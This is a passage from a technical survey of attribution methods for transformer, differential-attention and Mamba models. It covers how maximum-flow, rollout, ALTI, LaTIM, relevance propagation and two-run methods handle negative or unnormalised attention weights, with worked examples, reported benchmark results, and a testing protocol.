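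Wang and colleagues also state that, when values are clipped to a fixed range, strong repulsion sends the two camps of a balanced graph with an edge between every pair of nodes to opposite ends of that range. They use this result to design a network with negative edges between nodes that have different labels or dissimilar features, and report better classification across nine datasets.

*Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a transformer to networks whose edges are already signed, such as those recording trust and distrust. Many nodes have few or no recorded negative relationships, so the method uses signed random walk with restart to find likely ones. The signs come from the data, as the model's own attention uses softmax and therefore has no negative weights.

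Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, treats a transformer's layers as time steps and its tokens as vectors of length one. The model uses softmax attention with the same weights in every layer and omits feed-forward layers. In its main stable outcome, all tokens become identical and point along the eigenvector of the value matrix with the most positive eigenvalue. With a single head, two groups of tokens pointing in opposite directions can also be stable against small disturbances. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) also analyses this case. Every attention weight in Altafini's model is positive, so two opposed groups of tokens in a transformer are not evidence of negative attention.

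No published method appears to use structural balance or the doubled graph to trace attention through a model with negative weights. Typical cancellation ratios in trained models are therefore unknown. It is also unknown whether a high ratio between two tokens predicts that removing one will have little effect on the other.

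## Maximum-flow analysis when weights are negative or unbounded

Attention flow treats the attention weights as edge capacities instead of multiplying them. Rows can have any sum, but the maximum-flow problem is undefined if any weight is negative.

### What the max-flow min-cut theorem needs

A cut divides the nodes into two groups, one containing the output token and the other the input token. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that lead from the first group to the second. The maximum flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut (the max-flow min-cut theorem). In the first three-token example, the flow between output token 3 and input token 1 was 0.4. The smallest cut there consists of the weaker edge on each of the three paths, and its capacity is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

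The proof has two parts. First, no flow can exceed the capacity of a cut, because the net flow across the cut is the forward flow, which is at most the capacity, minus the backward flow, which is at least zero. Second, a maximum flow leaves no route with spare capacity to the input token. The nodes still reachable through spare capacity form one side of a cut whose forward edges are full and whose backward edges are empty, so the flow equals that cut's capacity.

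Neither half of the theorem uses row sums, but both need non-negative capacities. In course notes from the University of Illinois, each capacity is by definition a non-negative number, and the flow on an edge must lie between zero and that number. The theorem therefore holds for sigmoid attention and every other design with non-negative weights.

The theorem also identifies unimportant edges, since raising the capacity of an edge outside every smallest cut doesn't change the maximum flow. *FlowPrune* (2025) uses the theorem to remove unimportant edges and layers before computing the flow, and reports close agreement with the full calculation on LLaMA and LLaVA, which both use softmax attention.

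### Capacities without a common scale

With softmax, each row of ½(I + A) sums to one, so no score can exceed one. Scores under sigmoid attention are limited by the output token's row sum in the top layer, which depends on the text and its length. A score of 0.6 in one text and 0.3 in another may therefore differ only because the row sums differ.

The scale of a layer can also change the ranking within one text. Suppose an output token gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to two middle tokens, whose own rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Leave out the residual connection and multiply the lower layer by a constant:

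| Scale of lower layer | Flow to input 1 | Flow to input 2 | Rollout, rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.42, 0.58 |

At a scale of 0.1, the lower layer is the only bottleneck and the scores are its column sums. At 10, the upper layer is the only bottleneck and all inputs tie. Abnar and Zuidema explain that rollout treats weights as proportions, whereas flow uses as much of each capacity as it can. This is why the constant cancels in the rescaled rollout. In a hybrid model whose recurrent layers have an arbitrary scale, all three rows of the table could describe the same computation. Making every row sum to one restores a common limit but discards any information in the row sums.

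Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, advise against comparing flow values between architectures, even for softmax models, and would compare only tokens in the same layer of the same model. They also extend the method to causal models, where tokens at different positions have different numbers of paths to the output. Their correction for this should give every input token the same score when all permitted weights are equal. With at least two layers and all weights equal to c, the flow between input token m and the position that predicts token n is (n − m)c, so the correct divisor is n − m. Their printed divisor, 1 + (N − (n − m)) − m, simplifies to 1 + N − n, which is the same for every input token and so can't correct for the differing numbers of paths.

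The assumption of equal weights suits sigmoid attention better than softmax. If all scores are equal, a causal sigmoid layer without position-dependent biases gives every permitted weight the same value, while a causal softmax layer gives weights of 1/i in row i.

### Why a negative capacity has no meaning

An edge with a capacity of −0.4 would need a flow of at least zero and at most −0.4. No number satisfies both conditions, so even a flow of zero is infeasible.

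Suppose an output token reads two middle tokens with weights of 0.5 each, and these read the same source token with weights of 0.4 and −0.4. The signed sum over the two paths is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. The smallest cut also has a capacity of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, but no permitted flow exists, so the max-flow min-cut theorem fails.

A negative attention weight subtracts information that still moves from input to output, so reading the minus sign as a reversed direction would misrepresent it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Maximum Flows* describes a convention in which a negative flow value means flow in the opposite direction, but the capacities remain positive.

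Dropping the lower limit of zero doesn't work either. The second path must then carry at most −0.4 and the first carries 0.4, so the total is zero, which matches the signed sum. But if the output token's weight on the second middle token is 0, the signed sum rises to 0.2 while the flow stays at zero, because the lower edge still forces −0.4 through a path that the model doesn't use. Two negative weights on one path also cause an error, because their product is positive but the path's flow would be negative.

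### Clipping, absolute values and the doubled graph

An analyst can make the capacities non-negative by setting negative weights to zero (clipping), by taking absolute values, or by using the doubled graph, in which each token has a positive and a negative copy. For the same example:

| Treatment | Sum of path products | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | 0 | Undefined |
| Clipping | 0.2 | 0.4 |
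| Absolute values | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Doubled graph | 0.2 positive, 0.2 negative | 0.4 to the positive copy, 0.4 to the negative copy |

Clipping removes the second path and makes the flow depend on the arbitrary sign of each head. If the upper head's weights become (−0.5, −0.5) and its value map also changes sign, the model is unchanged but the clipped flow falls from 0.4 to 0. Taking absolute values avoids this dependence, but gives a flow of 0.8 whether the two paths cancel or reinforce each other.

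The doubled graph shows that the source token reaches the output with both signs. A flow algorithm can't cancel these contributions because it only adds non-negative amounts. Subtracting the two flows afterwards gives the right answer here, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, but only by coincidence. With upper weights of (0.9, 0.3) and lower weights of (0.25, −0.6), the signed sum is 0.225 − 0.18 = 0.045. The two flows are 0.25 and 0.3, and their difference of −0.05 has the wrong sign. The signed sum multiplies the weights along each path, while the flow along a path equals its smallest absolute weight, so the two differences need not agree.

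A doubled graph can also count the same capacity twice. Suppose two paths with opposite signs meet at a token that attends to the source with a weight of 0.5, and every other weight on the paths has magnitude 0.5. In a single graph with absolute weights, the shared last edge limits the flow to 0.5. The doubled graph has two copies of this edge, each with a capacity of 0.5, so the positive and negative copies of the source can receive 1.0 in total.

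If the two copies of each edge share one capacity, the total is again the absolute-value flow. The signs then only split that total, and the split isn't unique. In this example, the 0.5 can be all positive, all negative, or any mixture.

### Generalized Attention Flow

*Generalized Attention Flow* changes both the capacities and the way of choosing a flow. Its authors developed it for softmax models without a causal mask. It computes one flow from all output tokens to all input tokens, using an extra source and an extra sink, and scores each input token by the flow that passes through it. There are three choices of capacity, where G is the gradient of the model's output with respect to each attention weight:

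- AF: the average of A over heads
- GF: the average of max(G, 0) over heads
- AGF: the average of max(A × G, 0) over heads, multiplying entry by entry.

The last two drop negative parts within each head before averaging across heads. If two heads have products of 0.3 and −0.3 for the same pair of tokens, the capacity is 0.15, not zero.

For signed attention, AF gives negative capacities and GF depends on the arbitrary sign of each head. AGF avoids both problems by using the product A × G. Dividing a head's attention matrix by k and multiplying its value map by k makes the gradients k times larger, so the product stays the same. This holds for any nonzero k, so the product doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign of a head or scale of an unnormalised layer. It estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were zero, so a negative weight gets a positive capacity when it supports the output.

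Clipping then drops the evidence against the output. In the running example, suppose the source token holds the value 1, the value maps leave it unchanged, and the output is the number being explained. The products along the two paths are 0.2 and −0.2, and clipping leaves a flow of 0.2. If the opposing paths share an edge, as in the double-counting example, the gradient on that edge is zero, and so is the flow. AGF therefore cancels opposing effects only where their paths share an edge.

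In the original differential transformer, clipping drops half of the total absolute value of the products in each row of each head. This is because RMSNorm makes the output insensitive to the scale of a row, so the row's positive and negative products cancel, apart from the effect of the small constant in the normalisation.

To choose among the many possible maximum flows, the method adds a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or its capacity. With capacities u_e and flows f_e, it minimises

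−F − μ Σ_e [log f_e + log(u_e − f_e)],

where F is the total flow and μ is a small positive number. This problem has a unique solution, and as μ shrinks the total approaches the maximum. The ambiguity was real. Reversing all the edges and swapping source and sink left the total the same, but the solver returned different flows for every sentence tested.

The barrier needs a flow strictly between zero and capacity on every edge, and clipping can make this impossible. In the clipped running example, the second middle token has an incoming capacity of 0.5 but no outgoing capacity. Its incoming flow must therefore be zero, where the logarithm is undefined, so an analyst has to remove such dead ends first. The edges to and from the extra nodes also have a capacity equal to the number of tokens, which is enough for softmax and sigmoid weights, but unbounded weights could exceed it.

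*Generalized Attention Flow* tested the scores on BERT classifiers by masking the top 10, 20, and up to 90 per cent of tokens and averaging the fall in the predicted probability. Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, later applied PageRank to the same three kinds of weight, linking neighbouring layers in both directions. The two papers report identical scores for the methods they have in common, so their results can go side by side (higher is better):

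| Method | Weights | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Maximum flow | Attention (AF) | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| PageRank | Attention | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Maximum flow | Attention × gradient (AGF) | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| PageRank | Attention × gradient | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |
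| Best of 11 earlier methods | Various | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

AGF beat all the earlier methods on every dataset except Yelp. The paper attributes the Yelp result to slang and typing errors but does not test this explanation. Much of the improvement comes from the gradients. With attention weights alone, maximum flow had the lowest score of any method on IMDB. When the weights include gradients, maximum flow and PageRank differ by at most 0.015 except on IMDB, where maximum flow leads by 0.118.

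When the experimenters masked the lowest-ranked tokens instead, AGF again did best on every dataset except Yelp. Two of the AF results for Amazon are identical to three decimals in both tests, probably because of a copying error.

None of these experiments used signed attention, so they don't show how much information clipping would remove from it. Azarkhalili and colleagues criticise earlier gradient methods for discarding negative gradients that may be informative, but their own method also discards them.

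### Are attention flows Shapley values?

A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the payoff v(S) of a group S when players join in random order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the tokens of one layer as players. They compute a maximum flow once, on the whole graph, and define v(S) as the part of that flow that passes through S. Each token then adds the flow through it to the payoff, whatever the order, so that flow is its Shapley value.

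They also state in their proof that blocking one token doesn't affect the others, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Metzger and colleagues object that such tokens can compete for capacity elsewhere in the graph. If the flow were recomputed for each group, a token's contribution would depend on which other tokens were in the group.

The difference appears in a variant of their example, where an output token attends to a middle token with weight 0.5, and the middle token attends to inputs 1 and 2 with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. At most 0.5 can flow in total from the inputs to the output.

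| Payoff of a group | Value of input 1 | Value of input 2 | Payoff of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of one maximum flow | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Its share of the barrier flow, for very small μ | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Sum of separate maximum flows | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Maximum flow recomputed for the group | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

*Generalized Attention Flow* uses a barrier to remove the ambiguity in the first row, and otherwise repeats the same proof. But the solution it gives is partly a convention, because it depends on the edges to the extra sink even though they never limit the flow. Without those edges, the values would be about 0.35 and 0.15.

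Metzger and colleagues define the payoff as the sum of separate flows, one per token as in the original method, and call the resulting Shapley property trivial. It is also trivial for the first two games, since any list of scores is the Shapley value of the game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. This includes attention weights, which contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposition that no such game exists for them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue for that proposition by assuming that the remaining weights are recomputed when a token leaves, but they keep the flow fixed in their argument for flows.

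The proof for a fixed flow therefore holds whenever the capacities are non-negative, as they are with sigmoid weights, clipping, absolute values, the doubled graph and AGF. With raw negative capacities, there may be no flow from which to define the game. The recomputed game is also well defined for any non-negative capacities, and it is more informative because it accounts for competition. However, its Shapley values generally differ from the flows, and computing them exactly for n tokens may require up to 2ⁿ maximum-flow calculations.

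Even then, the guarantees apply to the capacity graph, not the model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has zero flow in one layer but not in the layer before, the model has already extracted all the token's information about the label. That conclusion is unsafe when negative weights have been clipped to zero, because the model may still use the token through those weights.

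## Choosing how to treat signs, and testing the choice

An analyst who needs one score per token has to decide what to do with negative contributions. The simplest treatments are keeping the signs, setting negative contributions to zero (clipping) and taking absolute values, and these can rank the same tokens in three different orders. In this example, each token contributes through three heads, and a positive number means that it raised the score of the model's answer:

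| Token | Contributions | Signed sum | Clipped sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | −0.7, 0, 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The signed sum estimates a token's net effect on the answer, so it ranks token b first. Token a looks minor, although two heads use it heavily, because their contributions mostly cancel. The cancellation ratio helps to find such tokens. The clipped sum measures only support for the answer, so it ranks token a above token b and gives token c the same score as a token the model never used. The absolute sum measures how much the heads use a token, for or against the answer, so it counts both of token a's large contributions in full.

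These treatments make sense only for scores that stay the same when a head's attention matrix and value map both change sign. The product of an attention weight and its gradient meets this condition, but the raw weight does not. Another option is to measure the vectors that tokens contribute instead of scoring weights.

### Positive, full and absolute gradients

Many attention-based explanations of transformers follow GAE (Generic Attention-model Explainability), which clips. For each layer it computes

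I + the average over heads of G⁺ ⊙ A,

where G⁺ is the gradient with its negative entries set to zero and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It then multiplies the layers as rollout does.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, compared G⁺ with the full gradient G and the absolute gradient |G| in vision transformers. Absolute gradients highlighted the same regions regardless of the class being explained. In images with one object, full gradients failed to cover it. In images with two, they gave positive scores to the object being explained and negative scores to the other, whereas GAE often gave the other object mildly positive scores.

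Most of this evidence consists of selected pictures. In the one large test, the researchers joined each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs to a picture of zebras and computed explanations for the photograph's original label. Full and positive gradients did about equally well when they masked the highest-scoring patches first. When they started with the lowest-scoring patches, full gradients did clearly better, because this masked the zebras first and accuracy initially rose. They plot these results without giving numbers. The test also favours signed scores by design, since every picture contains a competing object.

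Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on single objects to competition between classes, arguing that all 1,000 classes rely on the same region, so the gradient has no clear direction in which to move attention. Competition can't have this effect in a trained model, because deleting the other 999 outputs would leave the target's score and gradient unchanged, but it could have shaped the weights during training. In their picture of a snail, the scores concentrate where the head meets the shell, which distinguishes a snail from a conch or a slug. Clipping may look better simply because it covers more of the object, including parts where support and opposition cancel.

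They get better pictures by explaining a difference between two classes, such as the score for "snail" minus the score for "conch". The signs then have a clear meaning, because positive regions favour one class and negative regions favour the other.

### Why the layers hardly multiply

The products of layers in GAE contribute very little to its scores. Expanding (I + W₃)(I + W₂)(I + W₁), where W is a layer's weighted attention, gives I + W₁ + W₂ + W₃ plus products of two or three layers. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, measured 2.3 billion entries of W in a vision transformer. The mean was 0.0000212, so an average row of 197 entries sums to about 0.004. Dropping all the products barely changed the results of masking tests. Comparing sign conventions in GAE therefore mostly tests different ways of adding up layers' contributions, and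 provides little evidence about signed products over many layers.

Cui and Fan also argue that the products are meaningless. If a model predicts a length in metres, each entry of W is a contribution in metres, and the product of two layers is in square metres. In their three-layer linear example, two input tokens contribute 0.044 and 0.052 to the output, so the second token's share is 54 per cent. GAE gives it 51 per cent. Multiplying all inputs by 10,000 leaves the true shares unchanged, but the products then dominate and GAE gives the second token 64 per cent.

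Multiplying signed entries of W across layers can also make two opposing contributions wrongly appear as support. For example, entries of −0.3 in two successive layers have a product of +0.09. An analyst who keeps signs should add the layers' contributions instead of multiplying them.

For signed attention, the order of clipping and multiplying also matters. Suppose a weight is −0.5 and its gradient is −2. Their product is +1, so the weight supports the answer, but clipping the gradient before multiplying gives 0. If the head's sign is flipped, the weight becomes 0.5 and the gradient 2, and clipping the gradient first gives 1. Clipping the product gives 1 in both cases. The two orders agree for softmax because its weights are never negative, so code written for softmax may use either.

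### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, add up what each token contributes as a vector before turning it into a score. In the models they study, normalisation follows the attention and residual connection. For a given input it acts as a linear map plus a constant, so the block's output at token i is

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constants.

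The vector T_i(x_j) is token j's total contribution through all heads, plus the residual connection when j = i. ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) scores each vector by how close it is to the output:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens j.

These scores are non-negative and sum to one in each row, whatever the signs and row sums of the attention weights. The matrices C therefore have the properties that rollout needs, and their product again gives shares. Because C already includes the residual connection, ALTI doesn't need the fixed factor of one half.

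ALTI's drawback is that it discards opposing contributions. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 1) and (−1, 1), so the output is (2, 2), with an L1 length of 4. Their L1 distances to the output are 2 and 4, so their scores are 2 and 0, and the first token gets a share of 100 per cent. But removing the second token would change the output to (3, 1), a change half as large as the output.

Strong cancellation can also make the formula undefined. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to an output with a single coordinate, the output is 1 and their distances from it are 2 and 3. Both scores are clipped to zero, so the sum used to divide them is also zero. This is less likely with hundreds of coordinates, but an analyst of a signed model should check for rows where the sum is close to zero.

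Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT and two related models. One measure was the average fall in the predicted probability after removing the top-ranked tokens (higher is better), and the other was the fall after keeping only those tokens (lower is better). For BERT on two sets of film reviews:

| Method | SST-2, removed | SST-2, kept | IMDB, removed | IMDB, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
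| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Most of the advantage comes from using direction. Scoring each vector by its Euclidean length instead of its distance to the output gave a first SST-2 figure of 0.134, compared with 0.300 for a version of ALTI that also used Euclidean distances. Length alone can't distinguish a vector that points towards the output from one that points away, which should matter even more when weights can be negative. However, all these models use softmax, so the results don't test that case.

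ALTI stops before the classifier, so its scores are the same for every class. They show how much each input token contributed to a representation, but not which class the representation makes more likely.

### LaTIM

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) extends this approach to Mamba. It follows each token through the convolution, the state-space layer, the gate and the output projection to get its vector T_i(x_j). It then scores the vector by its length, by ALTI's formula or by ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit measures how far each layer's vectors push the model towards or away from a chosen output token, and uses ALTI's non-negative matrices to trace this signed effect back to the input.

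The SiLU activation after the convolution makes an exact split difficult because it acts on a sum that mixes neighbouring tokens. If two tokens contribute 1 each, SiLU turns their sum of 2 into 1.76, but applying it to each token separately gives 0.73 twice, a total of 1.46. LaTIM applies SiLU to each part separately, so its split is approximate. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, the average error per layer was 0.21 in the first 16 layers, 0.45 in the next 16 and 0.57 in the last 16.

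Removing the activation and continuing training brought the error to zero. The resulting model scored 83.3 for translation quality, against 83.6 for a model that kept the activation and was also trained further. Both had an alignment error of 0.46. But retraining produces a different model. Wolf and colleagues' whole-block matrix avoids this by fixing SiLU's sigmoid factor at its actual value, 0.88 in the example. Each token then gets 0.88, and the parts add up exactly.

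In one test, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so the correct source of each output token was known. On Mamba-2, LaTIM found these sources with an average precision of 0.86 using lengths and 0.71 using ALTI's formula, compared with 0.49 for Ali and colleagues' matrices. On the original Mamba, the scores were 0.41, 0.47 and 0.36 respectively.

In German–English translation with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, LaTIM's lengths had an alignment error of 0.47, compared with 0.79 for Ali and colleagues' matrices. These figures are for each method's best layer, which an analyst couldn't identify without reference alignments. ALTI-Logit, which combines all layers, had an error of 0.67. Both tests concern where a token's content came from, so they can't show whether discarding signs loses information about support and opposition.

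Pitorro and Treviso used LaTIM to study retrieval errors. When a text contained several keys with different numbers, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 didn't consistently focus on the right key and sometimes returned the wrong number. When asked for the three most frequent words, models drew on the first two but often missed the third.

### Relevance propagation and MambaLRP

Relevance propagation keeps signs and holds the total relevance constant from layer to layer. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) calls the constant total the conservation law. This constraint replaces the unit row sums of softmax without requiring non-negative weights, but it doesn't limit the size of individual scores.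 For example, if inputs of 3 and −2.9 produce an output of 0.1 with a relevance of 0.1, they receive relevances of 3 and −2.9.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, start from gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output. This conserves relevance in a linear layer without a bias, but fails in three parts of a Mamba block:

- The gradient of SiLU also counts changes in its sigmoid factor. MambaLRP treats that factor as a constant.
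- The gradient also counts changes in the state-space layer's decay, write and read parameters. MambaLRP treats them as constants too.
- The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If they are 2x and 3x, the output is 6x², but gradient × input gives 12x², which is twice the output. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the total back to 6x².

After these changes, one ordinary backward pass gives the scores. On Mamba-130M and a vision model, the sum of the scores was close to the output score, and bias terms accounted for the difference.

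Rezaei Jafari and colleagues evaluated the scores by masking inputs in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. They subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second, so higher is better. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.72, ahead of Ali and colleagues' rollout (2.43) and attribution method (2.68). Those were early versions that cover only the state-space layer, so we can't tell from these results whether MambaLRP beats the whole-block matrices. MambaLRP's score fell to 0.14 without the state-space rule, 4.02 without the gate rule and 4.62 without the SiLU rule.

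A different test can reverse the ranking. In the copying experiment, MambaLRP's average precision was 0.22, lower than Ali and colleagues' matrices scored. Part of the gap may be because the researchers took their maps from the layer where copying occurs, whereas MambaLRP is designed to trace a prediction through the whole model.

When the parameters are treated as constant, a token gets no credit for making the model forget or retain other tokens. Rollout and ALTI have the same limitation because they treat the attention weights as fixed.

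Hybrid models need rules for both kinds of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes this easier by running relevance propagation on the graph that automatic-differentiation software already builds, so the method doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

### Signed scores from two runs

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, give tokens credit for changing the weights as well. They run the model on the original prompt and again with chosen tokens masked, and divide the difference in the log-probability of a fixed response among those tokens. For attention with weights P and values V, the change in output is

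Δ(PV) = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄,

where the bars denote averages over the two runs. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, the output rises by 1.6. Half of this (0.4 × 2) goes to the value and half (0.4 × 2) to the weight, whose share then passes back to the query and key. The identity doesn't use signs or row sums, so it should also hold for differential and sigmoid attention, though the paper covers only softmax and Gated DeltaNet.

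Comparing two runs also avoids an error that gradients produce when a function levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but gradient × input at x = 1 is only 0.034.

On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had a smaller area under the deletion curve than an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks. It did worse on all three tasks that required several keys at once. Liang and colleagues used signed scores for this measure and clipped scores for another, on which DeltaTrace did better on 12 of 13 tasks. They don't report both treatments on the same measure, so the results don't show which is better.

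| Method | What it restores | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped A × gradient | Non-negative scores | Loses opposition; inaccurate where the output levels off |
| ALTI | Non-negative entries and unit row sums | Loses opposition; no class-specific scores |
| LaTIM | A vector contribution for each token in Mamba | Approximation error, or a retrained model |
| MambaLRP | A conserved total, with signs | Treats parameters as constants; individual scores can be very large |
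| DeltaTrace | A total equal to a measured change, with signs | Two runs, and scores that depend on the masked prompt |

### Testing the scores

The cheapest test is to flip the signs of a few heads and their value maps, which should leave every token score unchanged up to rounding error. For layers with an arbitrary scale, such as normalised DeltaNet layers, the analyst should also multiply the matrix by 100 and divide the scale back out. The formulas already predict the results:

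| Score | Sign flip | Change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of A, signed or clipped | Fails | Fails |
| Rollout of absolute values | Passes | Fails |
| A × clipped gradient | Fails | Passes |
| A × gradient, clipped or made absolute afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| ALTI, LaTIM and relevance propagation | Passes | Passes |

A failure means that the scores depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model down. Good results on other tests can't make up for this, because an equivalent model would get different scores.

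When the rows don't sum to one, the analyst should compare the token rankings from normalising each layer with those from normalising only the final product. If the rankings disagree, they depend on an assumption about scale, and only tokens that rank highly in both are safe to report. The analyst should use more than one measure for the comparison, because measures can disagree. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) turned relevance maps into probability distributions and compared them with human gaze. For a vision Mamba, one measure showed almost perfect overlap while the correlation was close to zero.

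The analyst computes the same scores for the same text in a **randomly initialised copy of the model**, preferably with several random seeds. If the rankings are similar to those from the trained model, the scores mostly reflect the architecture. A causal mask and the fixed weight of one half in rollout can each produce a strong pattern before training. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

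**Deletion and insertion.** Insertion reverses the usual masking (deletion) test. It starts from a fully masked input and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, so the prediction should rise quickly. Signed scores need three deletion runs:

- Masking the most positive tokens first should lower the prediction faster than masking tokens at random. If it doesn't, the ranking misses what the model relies on, or the masked text is so unnatural that the model behaves differently.
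- Masking the most negative tokens first should raise the prediction. If only this run fails, the negative scores are unreliable, and the analyst should report support alone.
- Masking tokens with scores near zero should change little. If the prediction moves a lot, those scores may hide cancellation or effects through the attention weights.

The result depends on what replaces the masked tokens, so the analyst should try at least two replacements. Retraining the model on masked data avoids unnatural inputs but requires training a new model for every point on the curve. Cui and Fan object that if an outcome needs two things together, removing either one destroys it, so the test credits the whole outcome to whichever is removed first. Conversely, if two tokens repeat the same fact, removing one changes nothing. Masking such tokens separately and together reveals both problems.

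**Direct intervention.** To test a path, the analyst subtracts token j's contribution from a head's output at token i and runs the rest of the model. To test a token, the analyst replaces it and runs the model twice, once with the original token-mixing weights and once with the weights recomputed. If the scores don't predict the resulting change even with fixed weights, the method has mishandled the values, the normalisation or the feed-forward layers. If they fail only when the weights are recomputed, the token acts by changing those weights.

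This distinction matters especially in hybrid models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their linear-attention layers build the query and their softmax layers use it to look up information. A linear-attention layer can therefore determine which fact the model retrieves without carrying that fact. Rollout follows only the values, so it would not reveal this however signs were treated.

### A protocol for one prediction

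An example from Liang and colleagues can illustrate the protocol. A passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the question asks for the author of the play. The analyst wants to know why a differential or hybrid model answers "Shakespeare".

1. Choose the target. The log-probability of "Shakespeare" minus that of "Walton" gives the signs a clear meaning, since positive tokens favour Shakespeare.
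2. Recover the token-mixing matrix of every head or channel, including any normalisation after the head, and check its output, signs and row sums.
3. Choose the method. ALTI or LaTIM can show which tokens a representation drew on. To separate support from opposition, use relevance propagation or a comparison of two runs. In a hybrid model, apply the method to both kinds of layer.
4. Check that the contributions add up to the quantity they are supposed to explain, apart from known bias terms. Then flip the signs of several heads and rescale any layer with an arbitrary scale. If a score changes, correct the method before going further.
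5. Compare the ranking with those from another normalisation, where the method needs one, and from several untrained models.
6. Run the three deletion tests on a few hundred similar questions, with random orders for comparison. One passage has too few tokens to give a reliable curve.
7. Replace "the author of the play" with "the composer", first with the weights fixed and then with them recomputed. If the answer switches to "Walton" only in the second run, the phrase acts by directing the lookup, and a low score from rollout or ALTI doesn't mean that the model ignored it.
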